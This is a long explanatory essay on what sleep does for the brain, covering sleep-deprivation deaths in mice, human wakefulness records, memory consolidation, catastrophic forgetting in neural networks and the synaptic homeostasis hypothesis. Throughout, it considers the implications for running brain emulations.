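The most important recent challenge to a purely bodily explanation is *Sleep prevents brain phosphoproteome disruption to safeguard survival* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team kept mice in cages with about six millimetres of water on the floor. The mice normally slept almost 13 hours a day, but on their last full day alive they slept about six minutes. Half died within 108 hours. Other mice had soaked sponges to sleep on, and none of them died in 20 days.

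Two of the results count against the earlier explanations. Melatonin, one of the antioxidants that had helped Vaccaro's flies, did not keep the mice alive, and the blood-brain barrier looked normal. Neither result is decisive, because other antioxidants might have worked and a transporter could carry prostaglandin across a healthy barrier.

Ma and colleagues scored four signs of weakness three times a day to predict which mice were about to die. They then returned mice to dry cages after equal periods in the water. About 5% of the mice with low scores died, compared with 93% of those with high scores. The mice with high scores did not return to normal sleep even when nothing was keeping them awake.

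The two groups' brains also differed. Cells control many proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. For about a fifth of the 29,373 protein fragments the team measured, the amount of phosphate-bearing protein differed significantly between dying and rested mice. Mice that had spent just as long in the water but were not yet dying hardly differed from rested mice, so time awake or stress alone doesn't explain the changes.

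The team could also hasten or delay death. Mice died sooner if their excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, contained an overactive enzyme that attaches phosphate. A daily four-hour break, in which the mice slept for about 80 minutes, delayed death, and several were still alive after 15 days. The break did not help if the researchers kept the mice awake during it.

These experiments show that the state of the brain affects how soon a sleepless mouse dies, but not that the brain is the organ that fails. The overactive enzyme also increased the mice's need for sleep, so it might have hastened damage elsewhere in the body.

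Losing the ability to sleep is the worrying part for an emulation. An emulation without a body could not die of gut damage or inflammation, but its brain might still reach a state that rest could not reverse. More than half of the ion channels and transporters that Ma and colleagues examined had altered phosphorylation, and these proteins help determine when a neuron fires. An emulation that treated the proteins' properties as fixed could not develop this problem, but one that modelled the underlying chemistry might. If operators waited for obvious signs of weakness before letting such an emulation sleep, sleep might no longer help, and their only remedy would be to restore an earlier snapshot.

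### Eleven days awake

Randy Gardner was 17 when he set his 264-hour record in San Diego. The sleep researcher William Dement and the navy doctor John Ross observed him for part of that time. On the fourth day, according to Ross, Gardner mistook a street sign for a person and imagined he was a famous football player. On the eleventh day, when Ross asked him to count down from 100 in sevens, he stopped at 65 because he had forgotten what he was doing.

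Dement was more impressed by how well Gardner coped, and recalled losing to him at an arcade game on the last night. Both accounts could be accurate, since an arcade game constantly shows the player what to do next and mental arithmetic does not. An emulated researcher's work is more like mental arithmetic. After the experiment, Gardner slept for over 14 hours and seemed to recover.

Others have come close to his record or passed it. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) lists radio marathons of 168 and 252 hours, four students who stayed awake for 205 hours on a research ward, and one person who lasted 231 hours at home with about four hours of sleep. Guinness World Records later recognised Robert McDonald for staying awake for nearly 19 days in 1986, though apparently without brain recordings that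 could rule out short sleeps. Even closely watched volunteers probably had brief sleep-like lapses that their observers missed.

### From distortion to delusion

Researchers now rarely keep people awake for more than two nights, because most consider it unethical. Waters and colleagues therefore reviewed 21 older studies with 760 participants. Symptoms appeared in much the same order across the studies.

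| Time awake | Typical new symptoms | Clock time at a speed factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24–48 hours | Distorted sizes and shapes, anxiety, irritability, feeling detached from oneself | 1.4–2.9 minutes |
| 48–90 hours | Complex hallucinations, disordered thinking | 2.9–5.4 minutes |
| After 72 hours | Delusions | 4.3 minutes onwards |
| Fifth day | Sudden deterioration resembling acute psychosis | 5.8–7.2 minutes |

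Vision usually goes wrong first, through distortions, illusions or hallucinations. A distortion changes how a real thing looks, so that a room seems too large or the floor seems to move. An illusion makes one thing look like another, as when a jacket looks like an animal. In a hallucination, a person sees something that isn't there. Strange bodily sensations were the next most common symptom, followed by false sounds and voices. In one study, all 12 participants came to believe in the same imaginary hat.

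People doubt what they see at first, but as the experiences continue, they gradually accept them as real and then begin to explain them. One man was convinced that his fellow participants planned to stab him with a penknife, and another believed he was on secret missions for the president.

The order in which symptoms appear is better established than the risk to any one person. In the largest study, 350 soldiers stayed awake for up to 112 hours, and only 11% reported hallucinations or other changes in perception. In several small studies, every participant did. Many of the older studies used no standard scales, nearly 90% of the participants were men, and the stress of the experiments may have contributed to the symptoms. Still, every study found some change in perception except one of medical interns, who had slept for about two hours during a 32-hour shift.

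Most people recovered after sleeping for about half as long as they had been awake. In a few studies, some participants remained confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks. At least two of them had a history of mental illness, so sleep loss may not have been the only cause of their symptoms.

Nobody knows what causes the hallucinations. Waters and colleagues suggest that a tired brain relies less on its senses and more on its own activity, perhaps because of changes in dopamine or acetylcholine signalling. If so, an emulation in a sparse virtual environment might be especially vulnerable, because it would have less sensory input to correct its mistakes. This is speculative, but none of these signalling changes requires a body, so there is little reason to assume an emulation would be safe.

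An emulation's delusions could also be unusually hard to recognise. Psychiatrists treat it as a warning sign when someone believes that other people control their thoughts or that a person has been replaced by a duplicate. For an emulation, such beliefs could be true, because it might have duplicates and its operators could read and alter its mind. Operators would do better to ask for its reasons than to look for beliefs that would sound mad coming from a human. They should also ask early, while the emulation still doubts what it sees.

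### Does fatal familial insomnia prove that people die without sleep?

Fatal familial insomnia is a rare inherited disease in which people progressively lose the ability to sleep and then die. It is poor evidence that sleeplessness kills, although people often cite it as proof.

Fatal familial insomnia results from a mutation in the gene for the prion protein. The altered protein folds into an abnormal shape and makes normal copies do the same. It damages the brain directly, especially parts of the thalamus, a deep structure involved in sleep. *Fatal familial insomnia presenting with agrypnia excitata* (2018), a case report, attributes the sleep loss to this damage. According to *Pedigree analysis and genetic inheritance of fatal familial insomnia* (2025), patients also develop problems with movement, thinking and the control of automatic body functions, and die months to three years after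 the first symptoms. Any of these problems could contribute to their deaths.

A related disease strengthens the case that sleeplessness is not what kills people with fatal familial insomnia. The same mutation can cause a form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease if the gene differs at one other position. Panchin and Kovalzon point out that this disease is also fatal but does not involve the same total loss of sleep. Enough brain damage will kill a person whether or not they can sleep. Lost sleep may still make fatal familial insomnia worse, but we cannot infer from the disease how long a healthy brain would last without sleep.

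### The longest human case

The longest wakefulness for which there is human evidence lasted about four months, in a patient described by the French sleep researcher Michel Jouvet. The patient had Morvan syndrome, a rare disease that can cause severe insomnia and is associated with antibodies against the body's own potassium channels. Panchin and Kovalzon report that Jouvet's team monitored the patient's brain waves throughout and recorded 2,880 hours without normal sleep. The patient hallucinated for a few minutes each night, but could read newspapers, make plans and win at cards, and showed no disturbance of attention or memory.

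Jouvet concluded that people can live without slow-wave sleep for at least four or five months, and that the case made most theories of sleep obsolete. These are broad conclusions to draw from one patient. Other published cases of Morvan syndrome differ from this one, and winning at cards is a much easier test than months of difficult research. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that every human brain must become psychotic after five days awake.

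One possible reason is that the disease had disrupted the system that produces sleep. Gardner had to fight to stay awake, whereas Jouvet's patient wanted to sleep and could not. An ordinary emulation kept awake by its operators would be in Gardner's position, so his 11 days are probably the better guide. At a speed factor of 1,000, even the patient's four months would pass in less than three hours, so an emulation that ran overnight without sleep would be awake for longer than doctors have observed in any human.

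## What does sleep do for memory, and can machines learn without it?

People who miss a night's sleep remember less, and missing the night before they learn something does more harm than missing the night after. Quiet rest while awake seems to provide some of the same benefit as sleep. Artificial neural networks can learn without sleep, but they tend to lose old skills when they acquire new ones. To prevent this, several recent methods pause new learning between tasks so that the network can process what it has already learned. An emulation would learn in the same way as its original, so it would probably need some time offline, with little new input, even if it did not have to spend that time asleep.

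### How a memory reaches the cortex

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, can record an event after a single experience. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns more slowly but can keep knowledge for decades. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard account of systems consolidation, in which a new memory depends on the hippocampus at first and gradually comes to depend on the cortex instead.

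Suppose someone meets a neighbour's dog in the park. The dog's appearance, its name and the place activate neurons in different parts of the cortex, and the connections between these neurons are still weak. The hippocampus quickly stores a pattern that links them. The rest happens mainly in slow-wave sleep, through three brain rhythms that *Spindle-locked ripples mediate memory reactivation during human NREM sleep* describes:

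1. The slow oscillation of the cortex sets the timing. Each of its active phases opens a short window in which neurons respond easily.
2. During that window the thalamus produces a sleep spindle, a burst of activity at 12 to 16 cycles a second. Spindles seem to let calcium into cortical neurons, which probably makes their connections easier to change.
3. In the troughs of the spindle, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, much faster bursts at 80 to 120 cycles a second. During these, neurons that fired during the original experience fire again, in a speeded-up version of the same sequence. This is replay.
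4. Replay activates the cortical neurons for the dog, the name and the park together while their connections are easy to change, so those connections grow stronger. After enough repetitions, the cortex can retrieve the memory with less help from the hippocampus.

Researchers disagree most about the last step. According to multiple trace theory, the cortex takes over general knowledge, such as the fact that the neighbour has a dog, but the hippocampus remains necessary for the details of the meeting. In 2017 Takashi Kitamura and colleagues found that in mice, the cortical cells for a frightening memory form on the day of the event and then mature. Perhaps the memory is in both the hippocampus and the cortex from the start, and only their relative roles change.

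An emulation would need all three rhythms in the right order, as well as synapses that can change. If its designers simplified the thalamus, for example, it might replay its memories when the cortex could not store them. It would behave normally all day but fail to keep much of what it had learned.

### Blocking ripples and cueing memories

The rhythms could accompany memory storage without causing it. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested this by training rats to find food in a maze, then interrupting their ripples with brief electrical pulses while they slept. These rats performed worse in the maze than control rats, which received pulses between ripples.

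*Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports a similar result from a different design. Each rat learned two mazes a day and rested after each, but the researchers disrupted ripples after only one of the mazes. The rats learned the other maze faster.

Ripples also seem to matter when an animal adds to what it already knows. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) trained rats for six to eight weeks to link six flavours to six places in a maze. After mastering these pairs, the rats could learn three to six new ones in a day. They usually performed at about chance on the new pairs in the first session, then did well after a period of sleep and rest. When the researchers disrupted ripples during that period, the rats did not learn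 the new pairs rapidly. The disruption experiment used only four rats and did not separate sleep from rest. An emulated researcher would also learn many things by fitting new findings into a field it already knew.

A pulse that interrupts a ripple also disturbs whatever else the hippocampus is doing, so these experiments cannot show that the content of replay matters. Better evidence comes from experiments that strengthen chosen memories. In *Strengthening individual memories by reactivating them during sleep* (2009), people learned where various objects belonged on a screen, each paired with its own sound, such as a meow for a cat. The researchers quietly played some of the sounds while the people slept. After waking, they remembered the locations of objects whose sounds had been played more accurately than those of the other objects.

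Stimulating the human brain directly during sleep can also improve memory. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* describes an experiment on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Pulses to the prefrontal cortex, timed to match slow waves near the hippocampus, synchronized the patients' sleep rhythms more closely and improved their memory for pictures.

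An emulation's operators could presumably cue its memories much more precisely by activating the right neurons. This might help the emulation learn, but it would also let the operators influence what it remembers without its knowledge.

### How much does a lost night matter?

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments on total sleep deprivation in healthy adults. It reports effects as Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples.

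| Timing of the lost night | Participants | Memory impairment (g) | Impairment after correcting for missing studies | Average chance that a study would detect the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning | 1,616 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Before learning | 927 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 55% |

If memory scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who slept remember more than the average person who stayed awake after learning. For people who stayed awake before learning, the figure is about 73%.

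The last two columns give reasons for caution. Studies that found no effect appear to be missing from the literature, although the correction for them is only approximate here. Most experiments were also far too small. When studies have a 14% chance of detecting a typical effect, those that do find one tend to exaggerate it. Among the experiments on sleep after learning, those that reported their methods most fully showed little or no effect.

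Other research on sleep and memory has had similar trouble. Several laboratories tried to improve people's memory for word pairs by playing short bursts of noise while they slept. The predicted benefit fell from 0.99 in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021, where a negative value means that people did better without the noise.

Later sleep may reverse some of the memory impairment caused by a lost night. Among people who stayed awake after learning, the impairment was 0.41 when they were tested before sleeping again and 0.18 when they were tested afterwards. Newbury and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may hold new memories until the next chance to sleep. But the rested group may do better on an early test because sleep has just shielded its memories from new experiences, and the other group's tiredness may also contribute. Sleep loss impaired memory for physical and perceptual skills (0.45) more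 than memory for facts and events (0.22).

Shortening sleep may not be much safer for memory than eliminating it. Cutting a night to between 3 and 6.5 hours impairs memory with an effect size of about 0.29, and the difference from total deprivation is not statistically significant. An operator who halved an emulation's sleep might therefore save computing time without protecting its memory much.

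A sleepless night impairs new learning the next day more than it impairs memory of what was learned the day before. Lapses of attention probably explain some of this, since people can't remember what they didn't notice. Another proposed explanation is that a day's learning strengthens so many synapses that the brain has less capacity to learn more. In either case, a sleepless emulation would probably have more trouble learning new results than remembering yesterday's.

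Sleep also does not preserve memories exactly. In a common test, people study a list such as "nurse, hospital, patient", and many later recall the word "doctor", which was not on it. *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* found that people recalled more of the real words after sleep but also more related false ones, while making fewer unrelated errors. An earlier meta-analysis by Newbury and Monaghan (2018), *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, found no overall effect of sleep on true or false memories, and concluded that the result depends on list length and the type of test. If sleep does favour the gist of a list over its exact words, an emulation that kept notes might benefit from this without relying on its memory for details.

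### Can quiet rest do the same work?

Replay and ripples also occur when people and rats rest quietly while awake. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) combined 51 studies in which people learned something and then either rested, usually for about ten minutes, or did a demanding task. Rest improved later memory, with an overall effect size of 0.34. The benefit was very large in patients with amnesia (1.18), smaller in healthy older people (0.57) and small in healthy young and middle-aged adults (0.20).

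Even that small benefit is uncertain. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* (Humiston, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the same laboratory's earlier finding, following a plan published in advance. The result was not significant. In the newer meta-analysis, more recent studies of healthy adults found smaller effects. In studies where these adults did another task between the rest period and the test, the benefit was only 0.07 and not significant.

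The rest studies compare resting with being busy, usually over less than an hour, while the sleep studies compare sleeping with staying awake all night. The 0.20 for ten minutes' rest and the 0.28 for a night's sleep therefore don't show that a short break is nearly as good. Parra and colleagues point out that spindles occur only in sleep, so rest may leave out part of the process. *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn't work* reports that cueing memories while people are awake doesn't bring the benefit it brings during sleep.

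Experiments on waking ripples have also produced conflicting results. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, found that interrupting rats' waking ripples impaired their learning of a maze. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) report no such harm in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*. The tasks may explain the difference. Jadhav's rats had to learn a rule for alternating between arms of the maze, while the later experiment mainly tested whether rats could remember where they had found food. Working out a rule may depend more on waking replay than remembering a place does.

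### Why artificial networks forget

Learning something new can destroy what a neural network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a tiny network that judges whether berries are safe to eat is enough to show it. The network has two weights, one for redness and one for roundness:

safety score = w(red) · red + w(round) · round

Each feature is 1 if the berry has it and 0 if it does not. A score of 1 means safe and 0 means poisonous. After each berry, a standard learning rule changes the weights of the features present by equal amounts until the score is right. In task A, the network learns that a red, round berry is safe. In task B, it learns that a red, long berry is poisonous.

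| Training so far | Weight for red | Weight for round | Score for the round berry (should be 1) | Score for the long berry (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

Learning task B lowers the round berry's score from 1 to 0.5, because both tasks use the weight for red. Weights of 0 for red and 1 for round would get both berries right, so the network has enough capacity for both answers. Training on the long berry alone cannot reach those weights, because it never changes the weight for round. Alternating between the berries halves the remaining error each time.

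In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems because a cortex that learned everything at full speed would overwrite older memories, as the berry network did. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly without disturbing the cortex. It then replays them a little at a time, mixed with older memories, so that the cortex can find connections that suit both.

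Large modern networks have the same problem. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to identify 40 relationships described in sentences, such as the city where somebody died, teaching them in eight groups, one after another. The model answered 97.5% of questions about the first group correctly just after learning it, and none of them after learning the second.

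### Artificial networks with a sleep phase

Mixing in old examples works, but somebody has to store or recreate them. In 2022 Timothy Tadros and colleagues tried a method closer to sleep. After training a network on a new task, they fed it noise instead of real data, while a simple rule strengthened connections between units that were active together. Activity patterns from earlier tasks reappeared by themselves, and the network recovered some abilities it had apparently lost. The networks they tested were small image recognisers, much simpler than today's language models.

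*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline phase for language models. An ordinary language model can use what it reads in a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. In the first stage of this offline phase, the model activates some unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have recently learned. In the second stage, "dreaming", it writes its own practice material and gets rewards for material that improves its performance.

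The dreaming stage accounts for most of the gain in one of the paper's tests, of how well a model answered questions about newly learned text. Its score rose from 31.9% to 46.2% with the full method, but only to 36.2% without dreaming. The paper's title still overstates this result, which shows that one design benefits from its offline phase, not that every language model needs one. The method also relies on spare parameters, and a faithful emulation would not have unused cortex to switch on each night.

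In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) make the bolder claim that the main value of consolidation is to combine memories from different fields and so produce discoveries. They tested this in two systems: a language model that trained on altered versions of earlier material, and a program that stored claims from scientific fields and prompted a language model to look for connections between them.

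Zahn and colleagues' results for the language model are weak. Rehearsing material from a single field made no measurable difference, and combining fields made no significant difference in any of three models under matched conditions. The smallest model improved by 5.6 percentage points when the team let training change more of it, but the larger models did not, even after longer training. They attribute the gain partly to the mix of tasks in the test.

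The other system did better. All five pairs of fields it connected passed a check for genuine links, compared with at most one of five when the team paired fields at random. Five pairs are too few to establish a general principle. Sleep may still help people discover things, and the rats that suddenly mastered new flavours after a rest are some evidence that it does, but these machine experiments add little.

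### Protecting old knowledge without replaying it

Kim and Choi's own method, published in November 2026, prevents most forgetting without going back to earlier tasks. To see how, suppose the berry network has a rule against any change that would alter the score of the red, round berry. When the network learns about the long berry and lowers the weight for red by 0.5, it must also raise the weight for round by 0.5. Without seeing the round berry again, the network reaches weights of 0 for red and 1 for round, which are right for both berries.

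The real method is less strict. After each task, the network stops learning and goes through that task's data once more. A separate memory records which combinations of inputs the task used and how strongly, but it does not store the examples. During later tasks, it slows any change to the weights along each recorded combination by this factor:

f / (f + μλ)

Here λ is how strongly earlier tasks used that combination, μ is the amount of earlier experience, and f is a background noise level. If μλ is nine times f, the weights can change in that direction at only a tenth of the normal rate. The method also detects when a new category is about to take over the answers of a similar old one, as "city of death" might do to "city of residence".

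After learning all eight groups of relationships, Llama-3.1-8B answered 77% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 38% with ordinary training. The method also beat the replay methods it was tested against. A network can therefore keep old knowledge without replay, at least over a short series of tasks. It is less clear whether this would hold over a lifetime of learning, because the protected combinations never came close to filling the memory.

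Kim and Choi call the pause after each task "sleep". In a smaller model, skipping it after the third task lowered performance on that task by 32 percentage points once the model had learned a fourth, but lowered performance on the older tasks by only 2.5. During the pause, the network only assesses what it has just learned, without rehearsing older tasks. The protection takes effect later, while the network is "awake".

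The pause is probably useful because a network changes as it learns, so a record made halfway through a task would describe connections that no longer existed by the end. Going through the data again is also a limited form of replay, since it repeats the network's latest experiences but not its older ones.

### Does learning need sleep, replay or only time offline?

Storing new memories does not always seem to require sleep. Michel Jouvet's patient went about four months without normal sleep and showed no memory problems, and most people who miss one night still remember much of what they learned the day before. But nobody has measured how well healthy people retain new knowledge after weeks without sleep.

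The evidence that replay is necessary is stronger for brains, since interrupting ripples impaired rats' learning in several experiments. A substitute such as Kim and Choi's would be hard to give an emulation, because their method works by controlling every step of a training algorithm that brains probably do not use. Engineers would first need to learn the rules that determine when the emulated synapses change, and then alter those rules throughout the brain. The altered emulation might learn well without sleep, but it would be a less faithful copy of the original person.

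Some time offline is the most modest requirement, and it fits most of the evidence from both brains and machines. An emulation's operators could easily fail to provide it. Pausing the emulation would not help, because replay is a computation and would stop too. Giving the emulation a new problem whenever it finished the last one would deprive it of both sleep and the quiet moments when waking replay occurs. At a speed factor of 1,000, ten minutes of quiet rest would take only 0.6 seconds of clock time and, unlike a reset, would not erase the day's learning.

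Researchers could also compare these explanations more cleanly in emulations than in people. They could have an emulation study something new, then start four copies from a snapshot. One would sleep for eight subjective hours, one would rest quietly, one would rest with its ripples blocked, and one would keep working. All four could then sleep for a night before taking the same memory test, to reduce the effect of tiredness. If the resting copy did as well as the sleeping one, and the copy without ripples did worse, that person's memory would depend more on replay than on sleep.

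## Does learning itself create the need for sleep?

Learning probably creates part of the need for sleep. In many circuits researchers have examined, connections between neurons get stronger on average during waking and weaker during sleep, and a network whose connections only got stronger would eventually stop learning. But some recordings show no such cycle, and connections may also be able to weaken during waking. An emulation that can form new memories might have the same problem even without a body to maintain.

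### The price of plasticity

The best-known version of this idea is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, from Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Time to Be SHY?* (Tononi and Cirelli, 2012) describes sleep as "the price we pay for plasticity". Neurons usually signal something important by firing more, so a new signal can travel far into the brain only if the connections that carry it become stronger. Waking therefore strengthens synapses on balance. Stronger synapses use more energy, take up more space and leave less room for further strengthening. They also make neurons easier to excite, so important signals stand out less from the background. During sleep, the brain weakens most synapses while roughly keeping the differences between them, which is called synaptic downscaling.

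A neuron with three inputs illustrates the problem. Input A carries a useful signal, while B and C carry noise. All three connections start at a strength of 0.2 and cannot exceed 1. Each day, learning adds 0.3 to A and 0.1 each to B and C. If the neuron sleeps, it multiplies all three strengths by the same number each night to bring their total back to 0.6. The total reaches 1.1 every evening, so this number is always 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55.

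| Days | A, no sleep | B and C, no sleep | A ÷ B, no sleep | A, after sleep | B and C, after sleep | A ÷ B, after sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3.0 |

Without sleep, input A reaches its maximum strength on the third day, and the other two reach it by the eighth. The neuron then responds equally to all three inputs and cannot strengthen any of them further. With sleep, A settles at three times the strength of the others, and the neuron can keep learning indefinitely.

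The example would work just as well if the neuron weakened its connections slightly every hour while awake. Tononi and Cirelli prefer sleep because a waking neuron receives only the inputs its current surroundings produce, whereas spontaneous activity during sleep can sample all its inputs fairly. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)* describes a simulated neuron that fit its environment less well when its connections were weakened during waking, or when it stayed awake too long. Supporters of the hypothesis built this model, so it shows that the idea is coherent but doesn't show that brains work this way.

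The hypothesis would also explain the sleep-pressure curve S as a rough measure of how strong the synapses had become, because strong synapses make neurons fire in step, which produces large slow waves. Tononi and Cirelli suggest that slow waves in turn weaken synapses, so the process would stop by itself once the synapses were back to normal. They admit that the evidence that slow waves do this is limited and indirect.

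### Measuring synapses before and after sleep

Stronger synapses are usually larger, so researchers can test the hypothesis by measuring them. In *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle* (2017), De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues used electron microscopy to measure 6,920 synapses from the cortex of 12 mice. Four mice had mostly slept for about seven hours, four had been spontaneously awake at night, and four had been kept awake during the day with new objects to explore. The area of contact between the two neurons at a synapse was about 18% smaller after sleep than after either kind of waking. The two waking groups hardly differed, so time of day does not explain the result.

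The synapses that shrank did so roughly in proportion to their size, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the largest fifth did not shrink, perhaps because they hold well-established memories. The team, which included Tononi and Cirelli, had to kill the mice to measure their synapses, so it could not follow any one synapse from waking into sleep.

In *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep*, published in the same issue of *Science*, Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues did follow individual synapses. They tracked AMPA receptors, the proteins that pick up most fast excitatory signals. Of 383 synapses in four living mice, 58% had fewer receptors during the sleep phase than during waking, and 42% had more.

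The team also proposed a mechanism involving Homer1a, a protein that neurons make in response to activity during waking. Noradrenaline, a chemical messenger of alertness, keeps Homer1a out of the synapses. When noradrenaline falls and adenosine builds up, Homer1a enters the synapses and causes them to lose receptors. In mice without Homer1a, receptor levels did not differ between waking and sleep.

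The two papers differ on which synapses weaken. De Vivo's team found that the largest were mostly spared, while in Diering's experiment the synapses with the most receptors lost the most. Part of the second result may be a statistical artefact, because Diering's team chose the strong synapses by their receptor levels during waking, and unusually high measurements tend to be lower when repeated.

The more important difference for an emulation is what happened in mice kept awake. When Diering and colleagues kept mice awake for the first four hours of their normal sleep phase, Homer1a still entered the synapses, and the mice had no more AMPA receptors there than mice that had slept. De Vivo's mice, by contrast, still had enlarged synapses after about seven hours of enforced waking. Size and receptor number are different measures, so both results could be right. A tired brain may be able to begin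 some of this weakening while still awake.

### Sleep alone may not be enough

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can count the synapses on the same living neuron repeatedly. In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024) did this in a brain region that processes vision. The average neuron had 137 synapses in the morning, 153 by evening and 146 after a night's sleep. They then kept some larvae awake with a paintbrush and used drugs to make others sleep during the day.

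| Condition | Average change in synapses per neuron per hour |
|---|---|
| First four hours of a normal night | −1.7 |
| Rest of a normal night | +0.2 |
| Kept awake for the first four hours | +2.8 |
| Recovery sleep afterwards | −2.2 |
| Daytime sleep from melatonin, or from a drug that reduces noradrenaline | +1.0 to +1.7 |
| Daytime sleep from an adenosine-like drug | +0.9 |
| Daytime sleep from the adenosine-like drug and melatonin | +0.4 |
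| Daytime sleep from the adenosine-like drug and the drug that reduces noradrenaline | −0.8 |

Sleeping during the day did not remove synapses unless adenosine signalling was high and noradrenaline low. This matches the mechanism in mice and suggests that a sleep-like state would not necessarily weaken an emulation's synapses. An emulation that could learn but lacked these slow chemical signals might strengthen its synapses all day and have no way to weaken them at night.

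Engineers might also cause this problem if they blocked adenosine to keep an emulation from feeling sleepy. In Diering's sleep-deprived mice, a drug that blocked one adenosine receptor completely prevented the extra build-up of Homer1a in the synapses. An emulation with the same chemistry might then feel alert while losing one of its defences against the effects of staying awake.

The zebrafish results also differed by neuron type. One type gained about 15 synapses by day and lost about 18 at night, while many neurons of another type did the reverse. The larvae were about a week old, and adult brains may behave differently.

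### The case against the hypothesis

Marcos Frank of the University of Pennsylvania published the main critique, *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012), before any of these experiments. He points out that learning often weakens synapses. Animals rely on this weakening to learn, for example, that a danger has passed or that the rules of a task have reversed. Sleep can also strengthen synapses. If researchers cover one eye of a young cat, its visual cortex begins to favour the open eye, and after sleep the cortex responds to that eye more strongly.

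Frank also doubts that downscaling needs sleep. Neurons in a dish strengthen their synapses when activity falls and weaken them when it rises, so the silent periods of slow-wave sleep should strengthen synapses. Neurons can make some of these adjustments within minutes or an hour, which suggests that a waking brain could limit the strength of its synapses as it learned.

Brain temperature and stress hormones could also cause the daily cycle. Both are higher when rodents are active and when researchers keep them awake, and both can make synapses respond more strongly. De Vivo's comparison of two kinds of waking does not rule them out, since both waking groups were probably warmer and more stressed than the sleeping mice. If temperature or hormones are responsible, an emulation that does not model them might not have the cycle.

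Tononi and Cirelli reply that their hypothesis is about what sleep achieves, not how. Different brains could weaken synapses in different ways, and some synapses could strengthen overnight, as long as overall synaptic strength fell. This answers many of Frank's points about particular molecules, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They accept, though, that the hypothesis would be wrong if this overall reduction did not occur.

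That makes the recordings in Cary and Turrigiano's *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states* (2021) the most direct challenge. They measured synaptic strength in two areas of young rats' cortex after periods of mostly sleep and mostly waking, and found no difference. They also monitored the connections from the thalamus to the visual cortex in freely moving rats, and the responses stayed stable through long spells of natural sleep or waking. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Suppresses Brain Rebalancing* describes earlier work from Turrigiano's laboratory in which rats' neurons returned to their usual firing rates during waking, while sleep suppressed this recovery.

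The rats' visual cortex was still developing, so these results may not apply to adults. Still, the overall weakening probably happens in only some circuits, and the claim that it is the universal function of sleep looks too strong.

### Does waking push the brain towards runaway activity?

A network can become unstable without its average synapse getting stronger, for example if inhibition weakens. Some researchers therefore look at how activity spreads. The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of neurons that each active neuron sets off. If 100 neurons are active now, the number active after n steps is roughly:

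100 · σⁿ

σ is the average number of neurons that each active neuron activates in the next step. Starting from 100 active neurons, about 82 are active after ten steps if σ is 0.98, and about 216 if it is 1.08. Activity dies out when σ is below 1 and grows out of control when it is above 1. Many theorists think a brain works best close to 1, the critical point, where signals can travel far without activating the whole network.

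Pearlmutter and Houghton (2009) argue in *A New Hypothesis for Sleep* that learning pushes a brain towards instability. To link two events separated in time, a network must keep some activity going between them, and a network that can do this is also close to runaway oscillation. They propose that sleep restores a safety margin.

Keith Hengen, who had previously worked in Turrigiano's laboratory, and his team at Washington University in St. Louis tested a related idea by recording from neurons in the cortex of rats for 10 to 14 days. Waking experience gradually moved the rats' brain activity away from the critical point, and sleep brought it back. A rat's distance from the critical point was a better predictor of when it would next sleep than slow waves or its recent sleep. In the dark, time spent moving about was associated with a greater distance from the critical point, but time spent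 quietly awake was not. If emulations are similar, an idle one might need less sleep than a busy one.

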